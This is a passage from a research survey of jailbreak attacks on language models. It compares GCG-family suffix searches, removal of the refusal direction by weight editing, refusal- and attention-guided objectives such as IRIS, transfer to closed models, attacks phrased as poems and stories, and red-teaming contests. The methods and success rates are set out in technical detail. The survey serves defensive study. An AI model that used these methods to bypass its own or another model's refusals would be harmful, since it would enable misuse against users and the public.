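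Seven attacks appear both in this study and in the review by Xu and colleagues. Both studies drew their requests from the HarmBench benchmark, but they used different target models, judges and budgets.

| Attack | Average success, Xu and colleagues | Average success, He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 66.6% | 98.7% |
| CodeAttack | 54.6% | 90.7% |
| GPTFuzzer | 52.2% | 43.7% |
| PAIR | 50.2% | 60.8% |
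| AutoDAN-Turbo | 40.2% | 61.7% |
| CipherChat | 27.4% | 88.5% |
| BoN | 18.1% | 81.3% |

The same attacks rank first and second in both columns, but the order below them is quite different. The rank correlation between the columns is 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With only seven attacks, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. Equal budgets made the comparison fair within one study, but they did not make its ranking valid for another.

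### Search is ahead of measurement

Automated search is mature on open models. A program can find working suffixes without human ingenuity at each step, and methods such as BOSS improve the search in ways other researchers can test. But automating the search does not by itself make results comparable. How well it works on newer models is less certain, because so much of the evidence comes from Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. Chu and colleagues measured a 48% success rate for GCG on the later Llama-3.1-8B, where 39% of their questions succeeded without any attack.

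A careful team can now compare a few methods under equal conditions, as Xiao and colleagues did with GCG, I-GCG and GJO. Comparisons across papers remain unreliable, and the 2026 reforms have done little to change that for the GCG family. Xu and colleagues list GCG but didn't test it, He and colleagues cover only black-box attacks, and Menon and Cheng tested GCG but none of its descendants. Putting these methods on a common scale would require the same requests, target wording, judge and number of model runs, with one shared implementation of GCG as the baseline.

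## Attacks aimed at a model's internal refusal signal

GCG searches without using information about how a model refuses. In 2024 researchers showed where many open models represent refusal, and others soon used that finding in attacks. These attacks come closest to meeting the full definition of mechanism-guided, but their advantage over versions that don't use the refusal signal ranges from almost 50 percentage points to less than one.

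### Finding and testing the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. At each layer and token position, they took the difference, r, between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions as a candidate direction. They tested each candidate on separate instructions and kept the one that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, with little effect on the model's other behaviour.

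To remove the direction, they scaled r to length 1, which gives r̂, and changed every activation x to

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The product r̂ · x measures how far x extends along the refusal direction. Subtracting the component of x in that direction leaves the part at right angles to it unchanged. For example, if r̂ is (1, 0) and x is (3, 4), then x′ is (0, 4).

The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. After this change, they refused far fewer and gave answers that a separate safety model judged unsafe. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model responded to a question about the health benefits of yoga by warning that yoga could be dangerous.

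The removal test shows that refusal depends on the direction, and the addition test shows that adding it is enough to cause refusal. Neither test shows what the direction represents, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could be harm or danger rather than refusal itself.

Anyone with a model's weights can make the removal permanent by editing them so that no layer writes to the refusal direction. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the computing cost less than $5. The edited models scored about the same as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but consistently worse on a test of truthfulness.

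The edit nearly matched GCG as an attack on one model but did worse on another. On the HarmBench benchmark, it succeeded on 79.2% of requests to Qwen 7B, compared with 79.5% for GCG, which had to run a new search for each request. On Llama-2-7B, the edit succeeded on 22.6% of requests and GCG on 34.5%. These tests included the developer's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that in Llama-2's case contains safety guidelines. Without that prompt, the edit succeeded on 79.9% of requests to Llama-2-7B, but there is no comparable score for GCG.

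### Subspace rerouting

Winninger and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and looked for a suffix that would move its activations across the boundary between refusal and acceptance. They called this subspace rerouting and tried three versions.

The first searches for a suffix that makes probes (simple classifiers that read the activations at several layers) label the request harmless. The second tries to reverse the activations along the refusal direction. The third reduces the output of the few attention heads (which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) that seem most responsible for refusal.

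| Model | Probes | Refusal direction | Attention heads | GCG | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 91% | 95% | 94% (discarded) | 85% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88% | 53% | 14% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 40% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 54% | 34% | 53% | 0% |

The probe version beat GCG on all four models, though by only six points on Qwen. Winninger and colleagues filtered out refusals by their wording, used a language model to check the remaining replies for harmful content, and reviewed doubtful cases by hand. Extra computing time is unlikely to explain the gap, because their attacks took seconds or minutes and GCG can take hours.

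The attention version had the most detailed account of its mechanism: certain heads attended to the harmful words in the request when a jailbreak failed, and to the suffix when it succeeded. Yet this version did worse than GCG on Gemma, and its scores on the last three models are too high because it had several attempts. On Qwen, targeting randomly chosen heads in the last layers worked about as well, so the 94% is no evidence that the chosen heads matter.

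Winninger and colleagues attribute the poor results to their simple way of targeting heads. Another reason may be that a few heads are only one route by which a harmful request can lead to refusal, whereas a probe reads the combined result of everything the model has computed so far.

The difference between the first two versions is harder to explain. The probes had learned nearly the same direction as the difference of means, so both versions should have pushed the activations the same way. But on three models, the probe version scored 30 to 40 points higher. Winninger and colleagues suspect that they chose a poor loss for the second version. If so, the attack's success depended heavily on the details of the search as well as on identifying the mechanism correctly.

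They also varied the number of layers they targeted in Llama 3.2 1B. When they targeted one middle layer, the activations there crossed to the harmless side but drifted back in later layers, and the model refused every time. When they targeted three layers spread through the network, the attack succeeded every time, so refusal evidently isn't settled at a single layer.

Internal signals can also make an attack faster. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) added a refusal probe to AutoDAN, an attack that evolves variations of a handwritten jailbreak. On two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, this version matched or beat the original in about half the time when the probe used an early layer.

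### Adding refusal to GCG's objective

The cleanest test of whether the refusal direction helps an attacker is to keep GCG's search and change only its objective. Three teams did this and got very different results.

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, replaced GCG's objective. They searched for suffixes that reduce activations along the refusal direction, either at one chosen place in the network or everywhere, without using the text of the reply. They built one suffix per method for Llama-2-7B and scored the replies in three ways.

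| Method | No refusal phrases | Harmful according to Llama Guard | Harmful according to HarmBench's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal direction, one place | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Refusal direction, everywhere | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed from activations | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The claimed gain is the rise from 76% to 91% in the first column, which counts a reply as a success if it avoids the usual refusal phrases. This is a poor measure, because even with no attack (top row) 39% of replies passed, and neither judge found any of them harmful. With the new attack, one judge's success rate rose from zero to 9% and the other's from zero to 1%. Most of the replies in the 91% must therefore have avoided the usual phrases without giving harmful help.

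Cakar and colleagues also conclude that refusal is spread across the network, because suppressing it everywhere worked better than suppressing it in one place. Suppressing it everywhere did better in the first column and under Llama Guard, but worse under HarmBench's judge. With one suffix per method, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

Removing the direction directly produced harmful answers to more than half of the requests (bottom row), which suggests that the direction wasn't why the suffixes failed. They may have failed because the search was short. GCG also scored zero with both judges, so the experiment's baseline was weak.

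Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, kept GCG's objective and added refusal as a second term. Their method, IRIS, minimises

−(1 − β) × log(probability of the target reply) + β × Σ (r̂ · h)²

where h runs over the activations at the last input token in every layer, and β sets the balance between the two terms. They also changed the target. Instead of a standard opening, IRIS uses the reply that the model itself gives when the refusal direction has been removed.

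On Llama-3, GCG succeeded on 2% of 50 requests and IRIS on 58%. The refusal term accounts for most of the difference, since a version with that term and the standard opening reached 50%. A model that checks for harmful content judged the responses, so the result doesn't have the weakness of Cakar and colleagues' first column. However, the team chose its settings by their success on Llama-3, which probably inflates the final score somewhat.

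The contrast may arise partly because Cakar and colleagues' objective never rewards an answer to the request, so a suffix that makes the model change the subject could satisfy it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Winninger and colleagues also dropped the target text and still obtained harmful answers. Llama-2 may also be harder to attack in this way. When Huang and colleagues tried their Llama-3 suffixes on Llama-2, only 8% succeeded.

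The third team wanted to know why a suffix built for one request often works on others. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used GCG to build 10,000 suffixes for each of four models, 100 for each of 100 requests, and tested them on the other requests. For each pairing they measured the suffix's push away from refusal:

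push = (activation without suffix · refusal direction) − (activation with suffix · refusal direction)

The push predicted success on all four models, even after controlling for other factors. When it increased by one standard deviation, the odds of success rose about threefold on Llama 3.2 and 37-fold on Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between the two requests barely predicted success.

Adding the push to GCG's objective, however, hardly improved the attack. On Llama 3.2 1B, success across requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, and fell below 1.4% when the new term had too much weight. Rewarding movement at right angles to the refusal direction raised success from 1.5% to 2.7%, a larger gain, although such movement had been a weaker predictor. (That second test was much smaller, with 29 successes before the change and 53 after.)

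The push thus predicted success well, but deliberately increasing it had little effect. Ball and colleagues measured the push at a single layer, whereas IRIS penalises the refusal direction at all of them. This difference may matter, since a change at one middle layer wore off in Winninger and colleagues' experiment. The two studies also measured different things, as Huang and colleagues' 58% is for suffixes tested on the requests they were built for, while Ball and colleagues' 2.1% is mostly for suffixes tested on other requests.

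### Attention hijacking

The refusal direction shows what changes when a jailbreak succeeds, but not how a nonsense string produces that change. Arditi and colleagues found a first clue in a small model, Qwen 1.8B. They looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the harmful instruction, but with an adversarial suffix added, they attended to the suffix and contributed much less to refusal. A random suffix of the same length didn't have this effect. The evidence came from only one adversarial suffix.

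*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) studied the effect on a much larger scale, with 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and 741 harmful instructions. It focused on the markers that a chat system inserts between the user's message and the model's reply.

They took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to these markers, which made almost all of the attacks fail. Blocking other routes from the suffix stopped them only occasionally. When they repeated the test with an agreeing opening already written into the model's reply, blocking the route to the markers still defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. A suffix must therefore do more than get the model to say the opening words, which helps answer the question Dotsinski and Eustratiadis left open about why GCG's objective works.

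The researchers also ran the reverse test on 300 failed attacks, replacing the attention outputs at the markers with those from successful attacks on the same instructions. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that this route causes the jailbreak.

To measure how far the suffix takes over, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output t at the last marker into contributions from each part of the input. If s is the suffix's contribution, its share is

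(s · t) / (t · t)

and the shares of all parts add up to 1. GCG suffixes had shares at least one and a half times as large as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. Suffixes that worked on more instructions also tended to have larger shares. The rank correlation was 0.55 at the most informative layer, so the share accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in rank.

They then added a term to GCG's objective that rewards attention from the markers to the suffix. Each search used a single instruction. The table gives the average share of other instructions on which the resulting suffixes worked, according to a classifier for harmful content.

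| Model | GCG | GCG with the attention term |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% ± 2.1 | 20.9% ± 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% ± 0.5 | 9.5% ± 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1% ± 3.1 | 38.6% ± 2.8 |

The two attacks used the same amount of computation, so this is one of the few fair tests of whether knowing a mechanism helps. It helped on Gemma and Llama, but the gain on Qwen was within the margin of error. The comparison doesn't count the work of tuning the new term's weight for each model, which plain GCG doesn't need.

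An attacker could get much of the same gain without knowing anything about attention. When Ben-Tov and colleagues kept GCG's objective unchanged but started the search from a handwritten jailbreak, the improvement was mostly similar. They suggest this is because handwritten jailbreaks already hijack attention to some degree. That may be right, but other researchers had already been starting searches from handwritten text without that explanation.

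The attention term worked better for Ben-Tov and colleagues than a similar idea did for Winninger and colleagues in subspace rerouting. Winninger's group relied on a few selected heads and dropped GCG's target. Ben-Tov's group kept the target and rewarded attention across all heads in most layers, so they didn't have to decide which heads matter.

The same knowledge also led to a defence, which scales down the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's text to the markers. It reduced the success rate of GCG suffixes from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model, and lowered scores on tests of general ability by about two points at most. However, the suffixes were built before the defence existed, and many defences for image classifiers passed that kind of test but then failed against an adaptive attack.

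### Refusal is more than one direction

Later studies suggest that describing refusal as a single direction was too simple. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) compared removing one direction with removing two to seven. The attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 15% to 88% on Llama-3 8B and from 39% to 96% on Gemma 2 9B. On Qwen 7B, it rose only from 81% to 88%.

Some of these gains may be overstated, because the study reports the best number of directions for each model and its single-direction scores can be very low. On Llama-2-7B, it reports a 0% success rate with one direction. Arditi and colleagues measured 22.6% or 79.9% on the same benchmark, depending on the system prompt. Cakar and colleagues measured 54% or 62% on other requests, depending on the judge. The attack has no agreed success rate, even though it involves no random search.

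The number of directions an attack must remove may also depend on model size. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing one direction was enough for smaller models but not for those with 8 billion parameters or more. Attacks on Qwen3 8B had to remove at least three to succeed more than 50% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' results on models of up to 72 billion parameters, unless newer models differ from the 2024 ones or one paper's method of finding directions works better than the other's.

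Refusal may also have several components that researchers first measured as one. According to *Minionese* (2026), which summarises earlier work, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons or because the model lacks an ability, and found a different direction for each. Adding any of these directions had much the same effect, but removing one left other refusal components in place. The paper attributes this to a core that all kinds share, plus features specific to each kind that shape the refusal's wording.

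Removing one direction still changed behaviour in all 13 models in the original tests, but these findings mean that an attack built on one direction may work only partly on some models. An attacker can respond by targeting more directions, but a developer can also make the signal harder to target. According to *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), training a model on more varied refusal wordings can spread refusal over more directions and weaken attacks that remove it. The single direction may therefore be partly a product of repetitive training data.

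Some evidence also suggests that different kinds of model represent refusal in related ways. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) took the refusal direction from one model, translated it into another model's activations and removed it there. When the direction was translated from Mamba, which doesn't use attention, to Mistral, which does, the attack succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 27% for a random direction. The choice of random direction mattered, because in an earlier control that used a random direction translated in the same way, the effect had not seemed specific to the refusal direction. The attack also requires access to the second model's activations, so it doesn't work on closed models.

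### How far interpretability can guide an attacker

An attack based on a wrong account of how a model works may fail, or may succeed for reasons its designers don't understand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes current findings as the best available explanations rather than definitive ones. It gives the example of small networks trained on a problem from algebra. One team explained how the networks solved it, a second argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both were incomplete.

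Some interpretability tools also give unstable readings. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders, a related tool. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after replacing one word in a sentence with a synonym. Averaged over layers, the overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 across five small open models, where 1 means identical sets, so roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed the same. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.13 and 0.54.

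Some of this instability comes from the models rather than the tools. GPT-2, the oldest of the five, changed its next-word prediction after 21% of the one-word replacements. The results don't apply directly to the refusal direction, which comes from averaging activations over many requests, without these tools.

Detailed explanations can also fail when tested by intervention. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, traced how features influenced one another in Llama-2-7B during 30 attempted jailbreaks. Four attempts succeeded, and removing the three features the researchers had identified as most important stopped none of them. The researchers take this as a sign that jailbreaks work through many pathways at once, but four cases are too few to establish that, and the method may have picked the wrong features.

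So far, attackers have gained most from the crudest tools. Probes worked better than attention heads in Winninger and colleagues' tests. Huang and colleagues tried a version of IRIS that found safety features with a sparse autoencoder, and it did consistently worse than the version that used a plain difference of means. Attention hijacking is a partial exception, though its successful version also avoided picking out individual heads.

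Crude tools also need less compute. Barez and colleagues report that training a cross-layer transcoder, a more detailed tool, on a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours. They warn that published accounts of how refusal works could help attackers who have access to a model. For now, that warning applies mainly to simple accounts, because attackers can use them on large models with little compute.

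### Closed and frontier models

All these attacks need a model's weights at some stage, so they can reach closed models only by transfer.

Huang and colleagues tested this with suffixes built on Llama-3. They added their refusal term to both GCG and AutoDAN, chose the suffix that worked best out of 50 on one set of requests, and tried it on 50 new requests. SCAV, the strongest rival attack they tested, also uses a direction in a model's activations.

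| Closed model | AutoDAN | AutoDAN with IRIS | SCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 90% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 14% | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 86% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 76% | 60% |
| o3-mini | 28% | 66% | 40% |

IRIS improved AutoDAN on every model in the table. The gain on GPT-4o was ten requests out of 50, so its exact size is uncertain, but the consistency across models is convincing. IRIS also changes the target reply, so the refusal term may not account for the whole gain. AutoDAN starts from a handwritten jailbreak. With GCG, which doesn't start from one, IRIS raised success on GPT-4o only from 2% to 22%.

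IRIS lost its advantage over SCAV when an attacker could try all 50 suffixes on each request. SCAV's success rate on GPT-4o was then 92%, compared with 86% for IRIS. With more attempts, it matters less whether any single suffix works on many requests.

Transfer doesn't require knowledge of a model's internals, either. *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) suppresses refusal wording in the model's output without using the internal refusal signal, and also reports success on black-box models.

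Attacks guided by the refusal direction have reached GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were among the leading models in early 2025. Newer models have since replaced both, and none of the 2026 results above comes from a leading commercial model. Cakar and colleagues write that they demonstrated success "on frontier models", but their tables don't support this. The largest model they attacked successfully was Gemma 3 4B, with a 34% success rate, judged by whether replies contained refusal wording. On the 12B version the rate was zero. Those results also came from a separate, faster version of GCG that didn't use the refusal direction.

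Commercial systems may have protections besides the model's own refusals. When Huang and colleagues sent their prompts to OpenAI's o1 models, what appeared to be an input filter rejected some of the prompts before they reached the model. Suppressing the model's internal refusal signal would not disable such a filter.

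## Attacks written in ordinary language

Attacks on the refusal direction require a model's weights, which the developers of closed models keep secret, but many other jailbreaks require only a chat window. The attacker rewrites a request, in plain words or another form the model can read, until the model answers it. Some of these attacks came from a theory about safety training, but none of those described below came from measurements inside a model. Several were explained only months or years later.

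### Two hypotheses about safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two hypotheses about how attacks succeed: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. An attacker who uses competing objectives pits a model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. The model can then refuse only by ignoring an instruction that looks harmless, or by continuing a text in a way that its earlier training made very unlikely. An attacker who uses mismatched generalisation writes in a language, code or style that the model understands but that its safety training didn't cover.

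Wei and colleagues tested 30 attacks, most of them based on these two ideas, on leading models of early 2023. They used 32 requests from the developers' own safety tests and labelled the replies by hand.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Rules for the reply that exclude the usual refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| A prescribed opening that agrees to help | 22% | 0% |
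| A neutral opening instead | 6% | 0% |
| Best jailbreak from a public sharing site | 75% | 0% |
| Combination of several attacks | 94% | 81% |

The reversed rules and the neutral opening are controls that keep the form of the attack but remove the part that should matter if objectives compete. The reversed rules are a convincing control, since success on GPT-4 fell from eight requests to none. The neutral opening is a weaker one, because the drop from seven successes to two could easily be chance, and neither version worked on Claude.

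The theory also seems to have helped in practice. On GPT-4, the combined attack beat the best jailbreak that users had found, although its lead shrank to seven points (93% to 86%) on 317 further requests. Claude refused every request made with the users' jailbreak, probably because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, but the combined attack still worked on 87% of the further requests. *Jailbroken* also reports a 100% success rate on the first set of requests, but this figure counts a request as a success if any of 28 attacks worked on it.

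These attacks are guided by theory but not by mechanism, because the hypotheses concern training rather than a model's internals. The controls changed only the prompt, so they show that the wording matters but not that two objectives compete inside the network. A direct test would change the training, for example by adding refusals of requests in unusual forms, and check whether only the matching attacks stop working. Wei and colleagues couldn't do that with closed models and describe their evidence as "indirect confirmation".

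Wei and colleagues' best evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from comparing models. When they wrote requests in a standard computer encoding, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them and GPT-3.5 Turbo to only 3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was lower because it mostly couldn't read the encoding, not because it was safer, and 91% of its replies were neither a refusal nor an answer. If safety training doesn't keep up, a more capable model can be open to attacks that fail on a weaker one. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

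The mismatched generalisation hypothesis is less useful for explaining a jailbreak that already exists. Outsiders don't know what a developer's safety training covered, so they can attribute almost any successful rewording to a gap in it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tries to validate the hypothesis by combining attacks that a model resists one at a time. A success would fit the hypothesis, but it would also fit competing objectives, since a combination can put more pressure on the model as well as take it further from its training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the specific reasons for these failures "insufficiently understood", and presents the two hypotheses as a prominent account rather than an established one.

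Research on model internals has begun to address these attacks. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) examines requests rewritten in unusual scripts, including leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking numbers and symbols. Wei and colleagues had already tested leetspeak in 2023. In three Gemma models, removing the refusal direction reversed 45% to 100% of refusals when the request was in Arabic typed with Latin characters, while removing a random direction reversed none. With leetspeak, removing the direction found for English reversed at most 2% of refusals. Refusal of a rewritten request therefore doesn't always depend on the same signal as ordinary refusal. Whether it does seems to depend on how well the model reads the script. The result for Arabic rests on one family of models, because seven others read the script so poorly that they left at most five refusals to test.

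### Poems and tales

Researchers discovered that adversarial poetry works before they could explain why. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent them to 25 models from nine developers. On average, 62% of the replies were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 20 poems, and GPT-5 nano refused all 20.

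Twenty hand-picked poems are a small sample, so the group also had a language model turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse. This is the better test because every poem can be compared with its prose original. The share of unsafe replies rose from 8% for the prose requests to 43% for the verse versions.

A few months later, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, hid harmful requests in 40 short stories and presented the task as literary analysis. They tested the same 25 models and one newer one, and reported an average success rate of 71.3%.

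| Developer | 1,200 requests in prose | The same requests in verse | Tales |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% | 80% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% | 85% |
| Google | 9% | 66% | 87% |
| Qwen | 6% | 62% | 91% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% | 78% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% | 91% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% | 53% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% | 48% |
| All models | 8% | 43% | 71% |

"Universal" overstates how well the poems worked. Most developers' models gave far more unsafe replies to verse than to prose, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's still replied safely to verse more than 90% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 replied safely slightly more often to verse than to prose.

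The tales worked on every developer's models, but it is unclear what the 71.3% measures. The study's captions are inconsistent about whether it covers all 40 tales or only the ten that worked best, and choosing the best ten would by itself raise the average. The study also gives no success rate for the same requests asked directly. The last column of the table can't be compared with the other two because the tales contain different requests.

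Both studies used three language models as judges, and people checked a sample of the verdicts. All three judges were also among the models under attack, and one of them had written the verse versions of the 1,200 requests. The rules for judging replies to the poems counted a reply as unsafe if it willingly engaged with a harmful request, even if it contained nothing usable. The human labels agreed well with the judges' verdicts, so these choices probably don't explain a rise from 8% to 43%, but they make the exact figures less certain.

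Attacks in verse weren't new either. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested 30 attacks, including one called "poems", which worked on only 12% of requests to each model. The later figures didn't come from a better understanding of models' internals. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't identify the mechanism and can't say whether their attacks work because of metaphor, metre, unusual wording or the narrative frame.

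They did notice that smaller models in some families refused more often, and suggested that these models fail to understand the metaphors. GPT-5 fits that pattern. The converted requests succeeded 1.5% of the time on its smallest version, 3.7% on the middle one and 6.1% on the largest. OpenAI's two open models show the opposite pattern, with success rates of 23% for the smaller and 9% for the larger. Model size had no substantial effect on how often the tales succeeded.

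The group took its general explanation from the hypotheses in *Jailbroken*. The group attributes the success of the poems mainly to mismatched generalisation and that of the tales to both hypotheses together, but adds that both probably play a part in each attack. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) links the poetry results to the same source. These labels are plausible, but they came after the results and would have fitted other results about as well.

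The second paper therefore proposes a programme of interpretability research. The first step is to compare a model's attention patterns as it reads a poem or tale with its patterns as it reads a plain request with the same harmful aim. If they differ, the researchers want to know why the effect appears in so many models. One possibility they raise is that separately trained networks converge on similar internal structures and so share the same weaknesses. They hope the answers will lead to defences that recognise a harmful aim whatever its form.

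The proposed comparison would also need harmless poems as a control. A model presumably attends to verse differently from prose whatever the subject, so a difference in attention alone wouldn't explain a jailbreak. The harmless poems would show which differences come from verse itself. Researchers would still have to intervene to show that the remaining differences matter, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did for GCG when they blocked attention from the suffix and the attacks failed.

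Bisconti and colleagues also argue that there are far too many literary and cultural forms for developers to block one by one. If they are right, researchers could keep publishing new jailbreaks of this kind for years, each with a high success rate, without learning more about why models fail.

### People against automated search

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their methods to each one. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

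The team used gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human contestants. It could compute gradients on open models, but found gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommends the other three methods. In the automated search, one language model proposes new versions of an attack, another scores them, and the program builds on the better ones. The search tried codes, languages, formats and disguises, and the team noticed no completely new strategy. Although automated, the search used the same kinds of tricks as people do and no information about the target's internals.

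More than 500 people took part in the human contest. On each of 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of cases within 800 queries.

This comparison favours the people, because the search had one run at each scenario and the contestants had many. If 100 people each had a 5% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Nasr and colleagues point this out and expect that repeated runs would help the search considerably.

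Individual contestants' results were much closer to the search's. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. So in late 2025 an automated method could match a skilled person but not a crowd. Even this comparison is approximate, because the contestants put more effort into some scenarios than others.

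### Public competitions

Two larger competitions indicate how often people succeed against leading models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition from spring 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another from late 2025. Contestants in the later one had to hide instructions in material an agent would read, and usually also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack.

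| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | about 3.2% |

The contestants broke every model in both competitions. In the second, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The tasks in the two competitions were different, so the similar totals don't show that models were equally secure in both. The success rates also depend on whether they are calculated per attempt or per submission. In the second competition, contestants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded, four times the rate per attempt.

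Attackers' skill and practice also affect success rates. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 9.3% without a filter and 23.8% with one. A filter that only blocks inputs can hardly make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who tried each version and how much they had practised.

Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the contestants as a group were neither running out of attacks that worked nor getting noticeably better. The competition has since held five more rounds between early 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, the company behind Beam, is co-sponsoring a new contest that it calls the largest so far.

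### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues argued in 2022 that real attackers don't compute gradients. This fits a longer history that Nasr and colleagues describe. In computer security, people use automated tools, but the best attacks rarely come from an algorithm alone. Gradient attacks on images were the exception, because finding one was a simple search problem.

The competitions fit this view but can't confirm it. Contestants mostly faced closed models under false names, so they couldn't compute gradients. Their methods show what works through a chat window, but an attacker with full access might choose others. Nasr and colleagues' preference for text-based methods is better evidence because they did have the choice. MITRE's "realized" label doesn't help here because it marks techniques with at least one real incident without recording how the attacker developed them.

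Records of ordinary use are another source of evidence. For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) collected 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets, two of which came from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON. They asked whether jailbreaks are more complex than normal conversations, and whether users' attacks were becoming more complex.

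They measured complexity in 12 ways. Some measures concern the text itself, such as its length, how varied its vocabulary is, how far a computer can compress it and how predictable a small language model finds it. Others estimate how hard it is to read or how much a reader has to keep in mind. To compare two groups of conversations, they used Cliff's delta:

δ = P(the first scores higher) − P(the second scores higher)

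where the two conversations are random picks, one from each group. A value of 0 means no difference in either direction, and they treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. Of 36 comparisons, 33 were negligible. The largest difference was in length, at 0.20. If ties are rare, a successful jailbreak was longer than a normal conversation about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

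The complexity of users' messages also stayed nearly constant over time, with an average δ of −0.025. The toxicity of the chatbots' replies fell in June 2023, apparently because of a model update. Creo and colleagues conclude that the limits of human ingenuity also limit jailbreaks, and that the idea of an escalating arms race is mistaken.

Their data don't support such a broad conclusion. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's message and the reply as toxic. That rule counts an exchange of insults as a jailbreak. It treats a polite question that obtains instructions for a dangerous chemical as normal conversation, and would probably do the same with a harmful request disguised as a gentle poem. The rule therefore tends to exclude the cleverest attacks from the set of jailbreaks in which the researchers looked for complexity.

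The measures have a similar weakness. A short, simple sentence can take weeks of work to find, and compressing it doesn't show how its author found it. A GCG suffix, by contrast, would look highly complex because its text is nearly random.

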